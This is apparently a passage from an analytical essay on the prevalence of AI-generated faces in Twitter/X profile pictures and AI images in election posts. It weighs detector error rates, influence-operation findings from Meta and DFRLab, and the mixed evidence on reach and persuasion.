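Ricker and colleagues call their result a "notable presence" of generated faces. The press release from Ruhr University Bochum opens by calling automated profiles a powerful tool for propaganda. In it, Ricker concedes that 0.052% "may not sound like much" but adds that such images "feature prominently on Twitter." Someone else could conclude from the same number that the threat is small.

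One reason for concern is that 0.052% is a minimum and covers only one image generator. Another is that a small percentage of a large platform is still a lot of accounts. Yang and colleagues' estimated range was lower, but they calculated that it meant around 10,000 accounts active each day, and wrote of "the emerging threats posed by multimodal generative AI."

A fake persona also needs more than a face. Futurism reported an early warning from researchers at Stanford, Georgetown and OpenAI that language models could write the misleading text that influence operations had needed people to write. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes "agentic" accounts on TikTok and Instagram, which use software to automate the research, creation and distribution of AI content. These accounts try to game the platforms' algorithms, which is different from running an influence operation, but the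 same tools would let one operator run many personas, each with its own face and voice. The count dates from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so it could reflect only the earliest use of such tools.

Before the Twitter count, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation were overblown. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarizes some of their reasons. Making higher-quality misinformation can conflict with a producer's other aims, such as seeming authentic. Personalized messages have little effect on most recipients because they don't pay attention to them.

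Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 cases of AI-made political content that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found that half the uses weren't deceptive and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation explains more than the supply does.

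The argument about cost applies well to profile pictures. An operator without a generated face can use a stolen photograph, a flag or a cartoon, and Ricker and colleagues point out that fake accounts have other sources of images. A generated face protects against reverse image search, but an operation can do without that protection. The 78 cases are weaker evidence about covert accounts, because WIRED could collect only the uses someone had noticed.

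*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of the sceptics' explanation. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because this lowers legal and reputational risks. In its account, social pressure limits deceptive deepfakes more than poor quality, cost or limited distribution does. If so, anonymous accounts are more of a concern, because their operators have no public reputation to lose (own inference).

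### Rare on the platform, common in operations

Meta found probable GAN pictures in more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in 2022. That share is not directly comparable with the 0.052% figure, because Nimmo and Agranovich counted networks, and a network qualifies even if only some of its accounts have such a picture. Networks also vary greatly in size, and the smallest Meta had found by then had three accounts.

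An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, including ten influence operations with 100 accounts each. Seven of the operations use generated faces, on 300 accounts in total, and nobody else on the platform does. Then 70% of the operations and 30% of their accounts use generated faces, but only 0.03% of all accounts on the platform do.

More generally, the prevalence *p* depends on three quantities:

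*p* = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *g*

Here *a* is the share of accounts that belong to influence operations, *f* is the share of those accounts with a generated face, and *g* is the share of all other accounts with one. The last term can't be negative, so *a* × *f* can't exceed *p*. With *p* at 0.052%, influence operations could make up at most 0.17% of the sampled accounts if 30% of their accounts used StyleGAN2 faces, but up to 5.2% if only 1% did (own calculations). The study therefore puts an upper limit on how many accounts could both belong to an operation and use a StyleGAN2 face, but it doesn't limit the number of operations or show how many of them rely on generated faces.

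*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan et al., 2025) cites the Twitter count as showing "extensive use" of GAN faces among inauthentic accounts. But Ricker et al. sampled accounts of every kind, so their study doesn't estimate what share of inauthentic accounts use GAN faces.

Between 2018 and 2022, Twitter released records of accounts it had removed for taking part in influence operations. These records could have been used to estimate how common AI-generated faces were among such accounts. In *Visual Identities in Troll Farms*, Bastos (2025) analyzed all 40,407 accounts whose profile pictures could still be downloaded. Bastos used image-recognition software to sort the pictures by features such as gender, camera angle, emotion and sensuality, but didn't check which faces were AI-generated.

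The results show that operators have many alternatives to generated faces. A sizable share of the pictures seemed to be stock photos of celebrities and models. In one set of accounts aimed at Iranians, 77% used illustrations or cartoons. Even a perfect detector for generated faces would miss all of these accounts.

Meta's view that generated faces don't help operators evade its enforcement is somewhat reassuring. It is credible for the networks Meta removed, but Meta can't report on networks it never found, and the faces may still fool the people an operation is trying to reach.

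### AI-generated images in posts

An account with an ordinary profile photograph, or none, can still post AI-generated images. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Politics* that about 12% of the images in posts about the 2024 US presidential election on X were AI-generated. That is more than 200 times the share of generated faces among profile pictures (own calculation), although the two figures cover different years, kinds of images and generators.

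According to an earlier version of the paper, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, the researchers took almost 2.5 million images from posts that matched election keywords between July and September 2024. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to say in one word whether each image was AI-generated. The model gave a usable answer for about 90.5% of the images and classed 12.33% of those as AI-generated. About 10% of the users who posted AI images were responsible for 80% of those images.

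The 12% is much less certain than the 0.052%. The team tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI images and 1,200 real ones, where it reached an F1 score of 0.96. This score combines the share of AI images that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If GPT-4o missed AI images as often as it wrongly flagged real ones, both error rates were about 4%, and the true share in the election posts would be about 9%. If it wrongly flagged 8% of real images, the true share would be about 5% (own calculations).

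A higher error rate is quite possible on election posts, because none of the test images came from them. The real images came from a general collection of web images, and the AI images were GAN profile pictures from Yang and colleagues' dataset and pictures from two AI art websites. Election posts include many campaign graphics, memes and retouched photographs, which may be harder to classify.

Livernoche and colleagues tested their detector on more suitable material, 187,778 posts with images collected from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of Canada's federal election in April 2025. The detector, trained on images from many recent generators, flagged 5.86% of the images overall and 7.9% of those on X. In a test on 1,220 images from the same social media data, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images and found 77.9% of the AI-generated ones. Correcting the X figure for both errors gives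 about 9% (own calculation), the same as the first corrected figure for the US election. The match is partly luck, since the elections, keywords and detectors all differed, but it makes a figure in the high single digits plausible for election images on X.

Many of these images weren't disinformation. Livernoche and colleagues call every flagged image a deepfake, including jokes, art and simple logo edits. They used a second AI model to sort the images by purpose, and it put 49% of them in the "benign" and "non-political" categories. The others included images that attacked politicians, promoted parties, suggested conspiracies or imitated news photographs.

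Political campaigns also use AI openly, from accounts in their own names. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, April 2026) reported that most US state laws on deepfaked political content only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that lawmakers would end up "addressing yesterday's problems." A deepfake from a candidate's official account could reach many voters without adding to a count of AI-generated profile pictures.

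### Reach and persuasion

The fake-image accounts had few followers, but follower counts are a poor measure of how many people saw their tweets. The English tweets from the February network each mentioned a particular user, which put them in front of people who didn't follow the account. Accounts with no audience can also make a popular post look even more popular by retweeting it. Ricker and colleagues didn't collect view counts, so the size of the accounts' audience is unknown.

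Studies of posted images do have view counts, but the results are mixed. In the Canadian data, the flagged images received only 0.52% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.12%. On average, a post with a flagged image drew about one-sixteenth as many views as a post without one in the X sample (own calculation). Realistic fabrications that looked like news, however, got more views than most other types of political image. The researchers left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. That rule would also have excluded more than half of the fake-image accounts in the Twitter study, which had a median of 60 followers.

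*The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) identified only 556 tweets with synthetic images or videos between December 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes the week of the profile-picture count. These tweets had more than 1.5 billion views in total, or about 2.7 million each (own calculation). They were found through Community Notes, X's program for letting users add context to misleading posts. Users are more likely to annotate a post that many people have already seen, so the average can't be used to estimate the views of a typical AI image. But the total shows that a few hundred posts can be viewed more than a billion times, so rarity alone does not prove that synthetic media has little effect.

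Exposure to an image is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. *The Meme Is the Message*, an analysis of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US campaign, found that whether an image was a meme predicted engagement better than whether AI had made it, though AI-generated memes did especially well. Engagement here means likes and comments, which people also leave on things they find funny or don't believe.

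The closest evidence on generated faces is an experiment by Mink and colleagues, which Ricker and colleagues summarize. Participants often accepted connection requests from LinkedIn profiles with generated faces or texts. Even those the researchers had told about fake accounts accepted 43% of the time. This suggests that a generated face is good enough to get a fake account into someone's network. The experiment doesn't show how much influence the account would have there, or whether a stolen photograph would have worked just as well.

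Researchers also disagree about how AI affects elections overall. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* says that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. The longer review behind it, *Don't Panic Yet*, warns that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions for 2024 didn't come true, but argues that there is too little data to dismiss the problem. Brookings' argument is stronger for fake accounts, because nobody has measured how accounts with generated faces affected their audience's beliefs.

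### What has changed since March 2023

Operators of fake accounts have moved on to newer image generators. DFRLab found an early case on X before the COP28 climate summit in late 2023, when a network promoting the summit's president mixed GAN faces with pictures of women in front of landmarks. In early 2024, it investigated a network that Meta and OpenAI later attributed to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. One of the network's campaigns used GAN faces, but another operation, probably by the same group, gave more than 100 accounts lifelike portraits from diffusion models. On Facebook, fake accounts backing a pro-Russian party in Moldova had pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 that included the upper body, and some still carried the generator's watermark.

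With these tools, an operator can describe the person and setting they want. The face can appear anywhere in the picture, so the eye positions that identified StyleGAN2 images no longer help. DFRLab found other clues, such as misshapen hands, misspelled text and near-identical "doppelgangers" on several accounts. DFRLab suspects that the STOIC operators made their portraits with Midjourney, which produces four variations at a time, and they had used several versions of the same invented person.

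Running the 2023 detector again could therefore be misleading. If operators have switched from StyleGAN2 to diffusion models, its count would fall even if the total number of generated faces had risen. The newer detectors that work for posts would overcount instead. The error rate of Livernoche and colleagues' detector matters little when around 9% of images are AI-generated, but among profile pictures its false alarms would far outnumber the generated faces.

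The pictures have also become harder to collect since Twitter ended the free access that both early counts relied on. Livernoche and colleagues paid for a subscription to X's data service and collected posts that matched election keywords. This works for studying an election, but a platform-wide estimate needs a random sample of all tweets. Bastos reports that the archive of influence operations has been deleted since Elon Musk bought the company, but offers the analyzed data to other researchers on reasonable request, subject to Twitter's terms.

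Researchers might also be able to request a new sample of profile pictures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40 of the act requires very large platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections and public debate.

No later count of generated profile pictures on X appears to have been published. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of deceptive practices on social media, cites only the two early counts, by Ricker and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Newer measurements focus on posts. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers searched four platforms by keyword, collected 10,722 recent posts to see which carried AI labels, and annotated 500 of them by hand. They didn't examine profile pictures.
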